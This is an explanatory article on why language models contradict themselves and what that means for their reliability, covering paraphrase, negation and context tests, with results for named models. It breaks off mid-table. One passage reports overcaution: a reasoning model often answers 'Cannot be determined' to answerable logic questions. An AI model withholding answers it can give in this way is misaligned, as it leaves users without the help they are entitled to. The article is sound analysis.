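# Why consistency matters for deploying language models: trust, reliability and contradictory outputs

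## What does it mean for a language model to contradict itself?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them factual questions every day. A model contradicts itself when it gives two answers that cannot both be true, given the same facts and the same reading of the question.

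Researchers look for contradictions with groups of questions whose correct answers fix one another. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 such groups, which they call families. One of them grows out of a question about cats:

| Version | Question | Answer that logic requires |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Is it true that cats are mammals? | Yes |
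| Double negation | Is it false that cats are not mammals? | Yes |
| Negation | Is it false that cats are mammals? | No |
| Rewording | Based on established facts, is the statement "cats are mammals" accurate? | Yes |

(Gu and Chen word the double negation more heavily, with two capitalised NOTs, and their own negation uses three negatives, which cancel to one.) Negated questions can be ambiguous in English. Another of Gu and Chen's families contains the question "Is the ground not wet?", and the answer key gives "No", meaning that the ground is wet. Many people would say "No" to mean that it is dry. If a model's two answers clash only because it read the question the other way, it has misunderstood the question rather than contradicted itself.

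A model is consistent on the cat family if its answers can all be true together. The answers "yes, yes, no, yes" are consistent. So are "no, no, yes, no", because they could all be true if cats were not mammals. Gu and Chen use a stricter measure, "family consistency", which counts a family only when every answer in it is correct. The second set of answers would fail this measure because it tests correctness as well as consistency.

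### How wording and chance change an answer

Given a question, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program samples one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. Nothing in this process checks the new answer against answers the model gave in other conversations.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly each token is picked. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1, "Yes" has probability 0.7 and "No" has 0.3. Two runs of the same question then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.84 and 0.16, and the runs disagree 26% of the time. At temperature zero, the program always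 takes the most probable token, so the answer is always "Yes".

The model computes its probabilities from all the preceding words, so rewording the question changes them. If the new wording lowers the probability of "Yes" to 0.45, answers to the two wordings conflict 52% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to zero removes chance, but in this example it makes the answers conflict every time.

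In practice, even temperature zero does not remove chance entirely. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is, affects the order of addition. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in the early tokens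 can lead to different chains of thought and so affect accuracy.

### Four tests

Running the same prompt several times shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) ran a prompt five times and divided the number of distinct answers by five. The best possible score is 0.2, which a model also gets if it repeats the same wrong answer every time. The result depends on the temperature as well as the model. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Consistency in Language Models*, that a high temperature exaggerates inconsistency because it makes a model produce words it would otherwise rarely use.

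If a model's answer changes with the phrasing even at temperature zero, the phrasing is the likely cause. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had a language model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Making sure that a paraphrase asks the same thing is difficult, so they also had a language model judge whether the request was unchanged and used a separate program to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators who reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a few apparent contradictions may really be bad paraphrases. Four of the models were OpenAI's and ran on its servers, so rounding noise may also have slightly affected those results.

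A rewording test also has to track each question separately. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in one phrasing and 80 right in another. It may have failed the same 20 both times or a different 20 each time, in which case 40 answers switched between right and wrong although the average stayed the same. Faghih and colleagues found that average accuracy typically changed only modestly while many individual answers flipped.

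**Logical transformations.** The tester changes a question using a rule that determines what must happen to the answer. Gu and Chen group their rules by this effect. Double negation and the contrapositive leave the answer unchanged. The contrapositive of "if it is raining, the ground is wet" is "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A single negation reverses the answer. They also include a purely grammatical rewrite as a control. If a model handles this rewrite but fails on the negation, its problem is with negation rather than rephrasing in general.

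Ahn and Yin gave a model a question with several candidate answers and asked which were correct, then asked in a second prompt which were incorrect. In one example, the task was to find the largest whole number *n* such that 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000, and the candidates were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly picked 9, but when asked for the incorrect answers, it picked 9, 10 and 11. It contradicted itself by listing 9 as both correct and incorrect, and it also left 7 and 8 out of the incorrect answers. Repeating only one of the prompts might never have exposed this contradiction.

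It is unclear whether inconsistency under repeated, reworded and reversed questions is one failing or several. Ahn and Yin report that models with low inconsistency scores on repeats and rewordings often did badly on the reversed question, which would suggest separate failings. That evidence may be weak, though. Their error analysis found that several open-source models looked stable mostly because they kept returning empty or broken output, which the scoring counted as the same answer each time.

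**Irrelevant context.** The last test leaves the question unchanged but adds irrelevant text before it, to check whether a model can tell what matters to the question from what doesn't. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added one sentence on the same general topic that had no bearing on the answer. For instance, they preceded an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They sampled 30 answers with the additions and 30 without, then compared the two distributions to allow for the usual variation in answers. A model that answers "Yes" 60% of the time in both conditions therefore gets a perfect score, although any two of its answers have a 48% chance of conflicting.

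The added material can be much longer than a sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models with random documents, unrelated chat histories, and text that resembled the question but didn't help solve it. With a random document attached, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 84.4 to 72.0. At least 12 answers in 100 must have changed from right to wrong, and more if any changed from wrong to right. Text that resembles the question can mislead a model as well as distract it. Some models handle irrelevant material well. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) buries a short deduction among irrelevant rules. Most of the models it tested held steady with 32 such rules, and some made no errors with 128, but one version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% accuracy with 64.

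### Consistent and wrong

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as consistent if its behaviour does not vary when the input is changed in ways that preserve its meaning. Much current work starts from this definition. The models of the time, such as Google's BERT, filled in blanks instead of holding conversations, so a consistent model should complete "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___" with the same television network.

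Elazar and colleagues collected 328 such sentence patterns for 38 relations (birthplace, employer, capital city and so on) in a resource called ParaRel. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer per subject, comparing the model's answers to each fact across every pair of patterns. They restricted the model to a list of plausible answers, which makes the task easier. The best model, a large BERT, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs. It was right 48.1% of the time on the standard pattern and right on all patterns for 29.5% of facts. These figures don't measure the models of 2026, but the study's examples still show clearly how a model's consistency can differ from its accuracy. Each of the four cells below gives a large BERT's answers to three phrasings of one query.

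| | The three answers agree | The three answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Capital of Wales: Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw: Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg |
| **First answer wrong** | Maker of Yahoo! Messenger: Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Maker of iCloud: Microsoft, Google, Sony |

The Yahoo! Messenger error is a useful example because the question contains the right answer. Elazar and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of their definition of consistency and measured it separately. Their simplest baseline, which always gives the most common answer for a relation, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

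Training can also make a model more consistent but less accurate. When researchers trained a smaller BERT to give matching answers across phrasings, without the usual language-modelling training alongside, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% and its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. A consistent model can be wrong about everything, although a model that answers every phrasing correctly has to be consistent.

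### Matching text and stated confidence

Two answers can differ in every character and agree. Faghih and colleagues score 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Elazar and colleagues do not count it as a contradiction if a model gives a city as someone's birthplace in one answer and that city's country in another, and they left out relations with several right answers, since Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece. The reverse also happens. "Yes" to a question and "Yes" to its negation are identical strings and flatly contradict each other. Early studies mostly compared words; later ones, as Novikova and colleagues describe, moved to measures of similarity in meaning. (Some real differences between answers are harmless or even useful, which is another matter again.)

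A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A well-calibrated model can still contradict itself. If a model guessed at random on yes/no questions and always claimed 50% confidence, its expected calibration error would be zero, but it would change its answer half the time when asked the same question again.

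People turn consistency into a confidence figure. For example, if 27 of 30 runs give the same answer, they report 90% confidence in it. Wu and colleagues compare several such figures, based on repeated runs, paraphrases and added context, with models' self-reported confidence. Experiments are needed to establish whether any of these figures tracks the truth, because the definition of consistency does not settle it.

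### From paraphrase to logic

Researchers were testing language models for logical consistency before the paraphrase tests of 2021. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) tested BERT on deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so swapping the two should not change the label. But when BERT labelled a pair a contradiction in one order, there was about a 60% chance that its label for the other order would be inconsistent. Elazar and colleagues described their 2021 paraphrase test as one type of consistency among several, and cited earlier work in which models failed to give different completions to "Birds can" and "Birds cannot".

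Later work was more systematic. Novikova and colleagues credit Jang and colleagues with a 2022 classification that covers consistency under paraphrase and several logical requirements. These include negation (a statement and its denial get opposite verdicts), symmetry (as in the swapped sentences) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) writes such requirements as constraints on a model's probabilities, so that exactly one of "a golden retriever is a dog" and its denial should hold. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) goes further from the original idea and compares how a model uses a concept when producing text with how it uses the same concept when judging text. For example, a model might be asked to write a haiku and then asked whether the result is one.

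Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition of consistency across this literature, and some definitions that conflict. A consistency percentage therefore depends on which definition is used. For example, suppose a model answers five versions of a yes/no question, all with the same correct answer, and gets four right. If the answers are compared pair by pair, as Elazar and colleagues did, six of the ten pairs agree, so consistency is 60%. Under Gu and Chen's rule, the same five answers score zero.

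## What does a contradiction prove about a model's reliability?

In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on their 350 families of questions. It answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. They concluded that a model that contradicts itself "cannot be trusted" in legal reasoning, medical diagnosis and other work where many answers have to fit together, no matter how accurate it is on single questions.

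People give four arguments for conclusions like Gu and Chen's. They say a contradiction proves an error, discredits the model on other matters as it would a witness, shows there is no settled view behind the answers, and makes the help people get depend on how they happen to phrase a question. Only the first argument is a proof, and it proves less than Gu and Chen conclude.

### Finding errors without an answer key

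Suppose a tester asks a model *N* yes/no questions, each in two wordings with the same correct answer. If the two answers to a question conflict, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Let *d* be the share of questions with conflicting answers and *c* the share that the model gets wrong both times. The 2*N* answers then contain *dN* + 2*cN* errors, so

average error = (*dN* + 2*cN*) / 2*N* = *d*/2 + *c*.

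If *d* is 20%, the average error is at least 10%, so the average accuracy is at most 90%. The tester can calculate this limit without an answer key, because finding *d* only requires comparing the answers with each other. The tester needs an answer key to find *c*, because comparing answers doesn't reveal when a model has given the same wrong answer twice.

The ceiling applies to the average over the two wordings. With *d* at 20%, a model could be right every time in one wording and 80% of the time in the other. GPT-5.4-mini's errors were also concentrated in one wording. It failed the base question, the double negation or both in 15.4% of Gu and Chen's families, but it answered 98.9% of base questions correctly, so nearly all of those errors were on the double negation.

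When a question has more than two possible answers, two conflicting answers can both be wrong. The large BERT, for example, was wrong all three times when it named Microsoft, Google and Sony as the maker of iCloud. The average error is still at least *d*/2, but it can be higher even if *c* is zero.

Consistency checks are most useful when nobody knows the correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

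The researchers first checked the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the score should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Another check compared Leela's score before and after its own recommended move. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

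Fluri and his co-authors tested forecasting with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were leading models in 2023. They asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two numbers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 52.6% of 175 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. The hardest check used Bayes' rule, under which the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B. GPT-4's answers violated this rule badly in 58.8% of cases. When the researchers sent the identical question four times, they found less than a fifth as many large disagreements as with paraphrases, so chance explained little of this kind of disagreement.

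Fluri and his co-authors last tested bail decisions. If a court jails a suspect, nobody learns whether he would have committed another crime, so it is hard to say which decisions were right. But a worse criminal record should never help a suspect get bail. The researchers took the records of 1,560 real suspects, made ten better or worse versions of each, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but approved it when the record was worse.

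They call such failures a major barrier to trusting models with critical decisions. Their chess results qualify this claim, because Leela contradicts itself and still judges chess positions much better than the people who can see the contradiction. A single contradiction proves that a model's error rate is above zero. The size of that error rate depends on *d* and *c*, and whether the model is good enough to use also depends on how often the alternative is wrong.

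A 60% forecast is compatible with either outcome, so it may be unclear what it means for a probability to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its not happening. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between the forecasts and what happened (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Whether or not the event happens, this forecaster scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while two forecasts of 50% would score 0.50. The contradictory forecasts are therefore sure to do worse than this coherent pair. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent rival that scores better whatever happens. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to language models.

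The same loss can be expressed in money. A trader who sold a $1 bet on each side at 60 cents would collect $1.20 and pay out $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by treating the model's probabilities as prices in a simulated market and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee. Prices move as the trader buys and sells, so the guaranteed profit in the example is about 4 cents rather than 20. A pair of forecasts counts as a failure only if the guaranteed profit is at least about one cent, which is the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

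### The unreliable witness

A lawyer who shows that a witness gave two different times for the same phone call wants the jury to doubt the rest of the testimony too. Wu and colleagues compare their own test, which adds irrelevant context to a question, to cross-examination. If a model really affirms an answer, they argue, the answer should survive repeated questioning, and if the answers vary a lot, the model loses credibility. (They also found that steadier answers were more often correct, which is a separate claim about individual answers.)

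Bayes' rule shows how much credibility a source should lose when it contradicts itself. For example, you might have one of two sources that look identical, a careful one that gives conflicting answers on 2% of pairs of equivalent questions and a careless one that does so on 20%. You don't know which you have, so each has a probability of 50%. You test one pair and the answers conflict. The careless source was ten times as likely to produce this result, so the odds are now 10 to 1 that you have it, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

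If the conflict was the only one in 20 pairs, the probability of exactly one conflict is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.27, for the careful source. For the careless source, which would usually have produced more conflicts, it is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.06. The probability that you have the careful source is therefore about 83%. The 19 pairs without a conflict reverse the conclusion, even though the contradiction you saw may be the same in both cases.

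| What you learn | Probability that the source is the careless one |
|---|---|
| One conflict in the only pair tested | 91% |
| One conflict in 20 pairs | 17% |
| Two conflicts in 20 pairs | 72% |
| Someone tried 200 pairs and found at least one conflict | 50% |

The last row describes most of the contradictions that people share online. If someone tries 200 pairs, even the careful source has a 98% chance of producing at least one conflict. A screenshot of that conflict is almost no evidence of which source it came from unless you know how many pairs were tried. Researchers can run into the same problem. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random chess positions with an algorithm that bred positions to make Leela contradict itself, they found up to nine times as many large failures. This kind of search is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are.

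The argument also works only if the contradiction is evidence about the model's answers on other matters. A human witness's contradictions often have a cause, such as poor memory or a wish to deceive, that affects everything the witness says. A model's failures can be much narrower. Without its extra reasoning mode, GPT-5.4 got every version right in only 50% of Gu and Chen's families about stacked negations, but in 100% of the families that required several steps of inference. An error on "it is not the case that it is not true" is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.4 can follow a chain of deductions.

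Paleka and colleagues tested whether inconsistent forecasting systems are also less accurate. They gave several systems, built on eight language models, questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended, and compared each system's inconsistency with its Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts. One check was whether the chance of A times the chance of B given A equalled the chance of both. Systems that violated this rule more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions that a language model had written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where systems that contradicted themselves more tended to be somewhat more accurate. The sample of systems was small and excluded those that did worse than always answering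 50%. Paleka and colleagues also point out that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

A contradiction can be evidence about a model's other answers, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of contradiction. Fluri and colleagues' attempt to make GPT-4 more consistent through prompting also suggests this. They told the model to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Large violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large disagreements between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

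### Is there a view behind the answers?

Some philosophers think that a language model that contradicts itself may have no real opinion on the matter. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four conditions that something inside a model would have to meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, be coherent, work the same way across different subjects, and influence what the model writes. Coherence requires the same verdict on a reworded claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the verdicts differ, we can't say what the model believes about the cup and the dog. Herrmann and Levinstein note that for the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, a creature without some coherence would have no beliefs at all.

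Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree and don't demand that a model be perfectly coherent, because people aren't either. They also warn that an apparent contradiction may come from the tool used to measure a model's beliefs. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal state and outputs "true" or "false". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The model may have represented these facts correctly while the probe detected something else that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

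Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to predict text is *arational*, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it. In this it resembles a toaster rather than a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational. The text it learned from is full of contradictions, so a model that contradicts itself may be predicting text well. Standards of rationality do apply after further training that rewards true answers, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Today's chatbots have had both kinds of training, so when one contradicts itself, it is hard to tell from the outside whether it has fallen short of a standard that applies to it or reproduced a disagreement among its sources.

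Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes something. They take the probability that it will say yes to "Is it the case that *p*?" and divide it by the combined probability of yes and no. A model that says yes with a probability of 0.7 and no with a probability of 0.3 will often contradict itself from one run to the next, yet by this measure it has a stable degree of belief of 0.7. Repeated sampling from a stable but uncertain view should produce such contradictions. A change in the probability itself, say from 0.7 to 0.45, is harder to explain away when only the wording of the question has changed.

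In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to the more general argument that unstable performance shows a missing ability. They accept instability as evidence of this only when nothing else explains it equally well. For example, language models have had trouble counting the *r*'s in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, a problem that resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People have predictable lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the biblical Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this mistake that they have no beliefs about the story.

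The debate has mostly relied on examples like these, but Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the question on a large scale in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a system as having beliefs if attributing beliefs to it lets you predict what it will do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify the secret werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, recommendations and bets. They then inferred a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of its answers and used that number to predict the rest.

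This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every case correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable. The analysis also made some apparent contradictions look less serious. If a model puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet that pays two to one on it, it may be using the same underlying number in both answers but converting it badly in one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise reports that larger models passed its checks for consistent beliefs more often. The benchmark includes these checks because telling lies from mistakes requires knowing what a model believes.

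These results count against the general claim that models have no beliefs behind their answers, at least for strong models making yes-or-no decisions. A particular answer that changes with the phrasing may still have no belief behind it. But belief and reliability are only loosely connected in any case. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, although the dictionary itself knows nothing. Even if contradictions proved that a model had no beliefs, it could still be right 99% of the time, but we would lose a way of predicting its next answer from its previous ones.

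### Same need, opposite answers

Suppose two tenants in the same city have landlords who refuse to fix the heating. One asks a chatbot, "Am I allowed to stop paying rent?" The other asks, "Would it be illegal for me to stop paying rent?" Both get the answer "Yes". One of them has bad advice, as the argument from error already establishes. A further complaint is that nothing in their situations justifies giving them opposite advice.

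This complaint does not depend on knowing who got the wrong answer. It applies even where there may be no single right answer, such as when deciding how lenient to be with a late payment. Either decision could be defensible on its own, so the formula for average error can't be applied, but it still seems unfair to be lenient with one person and strict with another because of a difference in wording. Novikova and colleagues cite research on a related failing called norm inconsistency, in which a model applies different norms in similar situations.

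Fluri and colleagues tested how much phrasing affects a model trained to predict whether a case at the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase one fact in each of 500 cases. When they chose the fact at random, the decision changed only in a few cases that the model had already scored close to 50%. When they chose the fact that the model weighted most heavily, the decision changed in 50% of the cases where the model had originally found no violation, and in 7% of the others. The second experiment is a worst case, since real applicants would not know which fact to rephrase. Even so, an applicant's chances could depend on how a clerk summarised one event.

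Errors that depend on phrasing can be worse than random errors because they can affect some groups more than others. People's phrasing partly reflects their education, dialect and first language. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on one wording and 85% accurate on another. If half of the users choose each wording, its average accuracy is 90%, but those who use the second get three times as many wrong answers. If people who learned English as adults mostly use the second wording, they get more of the wrong answers. Novikova and colleagues report a similar problem between languages, citing a 2023 study that found discrepancies in medical advice when people asked health questions in different languages.

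A weakness of this argument is that consistency alone is a poor remedy. The chatbot could treat the two tenants equally by giving both the bad advice, which would help neither and leave one worse off than before. A model could also apply a discriminatory rule with perfect consistency. So arbitrariness is a reason to give everyone the better answer, which again requires knowing which answer is better.

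### Two models with the same accuracy

Most of the case against contradictions so far has been that they reveal or cause errors. To see whether they are bad for any other reason, we can compare two imaginary models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly. The steady model always fails on the same 10% of questions. The erratic model has an independent 10% chance of failing each time you ask it any question.

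| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 90% | 90% |
| Pairs of answers that conflict | 0% | 18% |
| Accuracy when two answers agree | 90% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of three | 90% | 97.2% |
| Chance that ten answers to one question are all right | 90% | 35% |

The erratic model contradicts itself on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs and is wrong both times on 1%, so the formula gives an average error of 18%/2 + 1% = 10%. The steady model has the same average error, but all of it comes from *c*, the share of pairs where both answers are wrong, and nobody can find those errors without an answer key.

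If you can ask more than once, the model that contradicts itself is the more useful of the two. A vote of three is right when all three answers are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%. The steady model's vote is always unanimous and still wrong 10% of the time. (Real models fall somewhere in between. They get some questions wrong every time, and voting does nothing for those.)

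This is compatible with the argument from error, because the two apply in different situations. Discovering contradictions should lower your estimate of a model's accuracy if you don't know how accurate it is. If you already know that its accuracy is 90%, they can't lower that figure and only show how the errors are spread. It is better to have errors that you can detect by asking again.

But the last row of the table shows a harm from contradiction that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a long report relies on the same fact in ten places and its author asks the model again each time. With the steady model, 90% of reports are right in all ten places and the other 10% are wrong in all ten. With the erratic model, 65% of reports contain at least one mistake, and practically all of those contradict themselves. Both models get one answer in ten wrong on average, but if a single wrong entry spoils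 the whole report, the erratic model is far worse. Gu and Chen had this kind of work in mind, and their conclusion is much more plausible for it than for someone who asks only one question.

Making a model's forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related forecasting questions and adjusts the probabilities until no trader could make a guaranteed profit from them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate. One reason may be that contradictions account for only a small part of the error. In the earlier example, changing 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% improves the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.50, while a forecaster who knew the outcome would score 0. Paleka and colleagues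 also note that a forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass their checks on paraphrase and negation without knowing anything about the future.

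## How often do current models contradict themselves?

Published rates range from about 2% to about 70%, depending on the model, the questions and what the researchers count. Few of these rates cover only strict contradictions. Some include answers that are consistent but wrong, and others include refusals.

### Logical transformations

Gu and Chen ran their benchmark, CRTBench, on five models in April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest family consistency, at 60.3%, and o4-mini, an older OpenAI model built for reasoning, had the highest, at 96.9%.

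A family counts only if all five answers are correct, so a model that makes occasional mistakes has five chances to fail each one. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered every version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got all five right in about 95% of families (0.989⁵). It scored 34 points lower, so occasional mistakes explain little of its score.

The two published scores also give a range for the share of families that contain a contradiction. If the base answer is right but the family still fails, another answer must conflict with the base answer. If the base answer is wrong, the model may have contradicted itself or been consistently wrong. The share therefore lies between base accuracy minus family consistency and 100% minus family consistency. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

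| Model | Base question right | All five right | All five right if errors were independent | Families with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 38.6–39.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% | 12.3–13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% | 8.2–13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 7.5–10.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% | 1.7–3.1% |

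The ranges assume that the answer key is right and that the models read every question as intended. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did better than they would have if their errors were independent, probably because a model that fails one version of a question often fails the others too. The two GPT-5.4 models did worse, which suggests they have trouble with particular transformations.

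Some versions are harder than the base question. In one family, the base question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, says that it is raining and asks about the ground. The answer follows directly. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is dry, it is not raining), so the model has to reason backwards to reach the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini got both the base question and the contrapositive version right in 72.4% of the families that had a contrapositive version, compared with 98.7% for the purely grammatical rewrite. A model that gets only the base question right has contradicted itself, but it may have failed the other version because that version is harder.

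More reasoning fixed some of these failures and created others. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting for how much they reason before answering, which is off by default. With the setting on high, GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's stayed at 86.6%, but it failed on different questions. The share of families it got right rose from 50% to 94% for stacked negations and from 84% to 98% for conditional fallacies, such as inferring from wet ground that it must have rained. For questions about "all" and "some", the share fell from 92% to 20%.

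Nearly all of that fall came from the answer "Cannot be determined", which GPT-5.4 gave 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it across the 250 questions in the "all" and "some" category. The answer is wrong in every case according to the answer key. GPT-5.4 gave it to 24 of the 50 base questions, so the problem was not confined to the reworded versions. Logicians dispute some inferences of this type. On the usual modern reading, "all unicorns are white" is true even though there are no white unicorns, and a model that reasons for longer may be more likely to take such cases into account. Gu and Chen, who checked every family by hand, regard the answers as overcautious. Without this category, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would have scored 97.7%, slightly better than o4-mini did on the full benchmark.

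Newer models still have trouble with negation when a question asks for a name or a fact instead of a yes or no. For example, a model that answers "Paris" to both "Which city is the capital of France?" and "Which city is not the capital of France?" must be wrong about one of them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of this kind, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in 2026, and found that they changed their answer in only 28.9 to 62.6% of cases. When the models did change their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city, so their difficulty seems to be with the "not" rather than the rest of the question. The six open-source models were least likely to change the answers they had been most confident about.

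People rarely ask which city is not a capital, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. They are more relevant to instructions and rules, which contain many exceptions and prohibitions. The form of a negation can also affect accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed greatly between negations with a prefix, as in "unlikely", and those with the word "not", although the content was the same.

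### Rewordings

Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then took the most common grade across all the wordings of a question. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the OpenAI models they tested on factual questions:

| Question set | Right in the original wording | Right by majority across wordings | Original grade differs from the majority | More than one grade across wordings |
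|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

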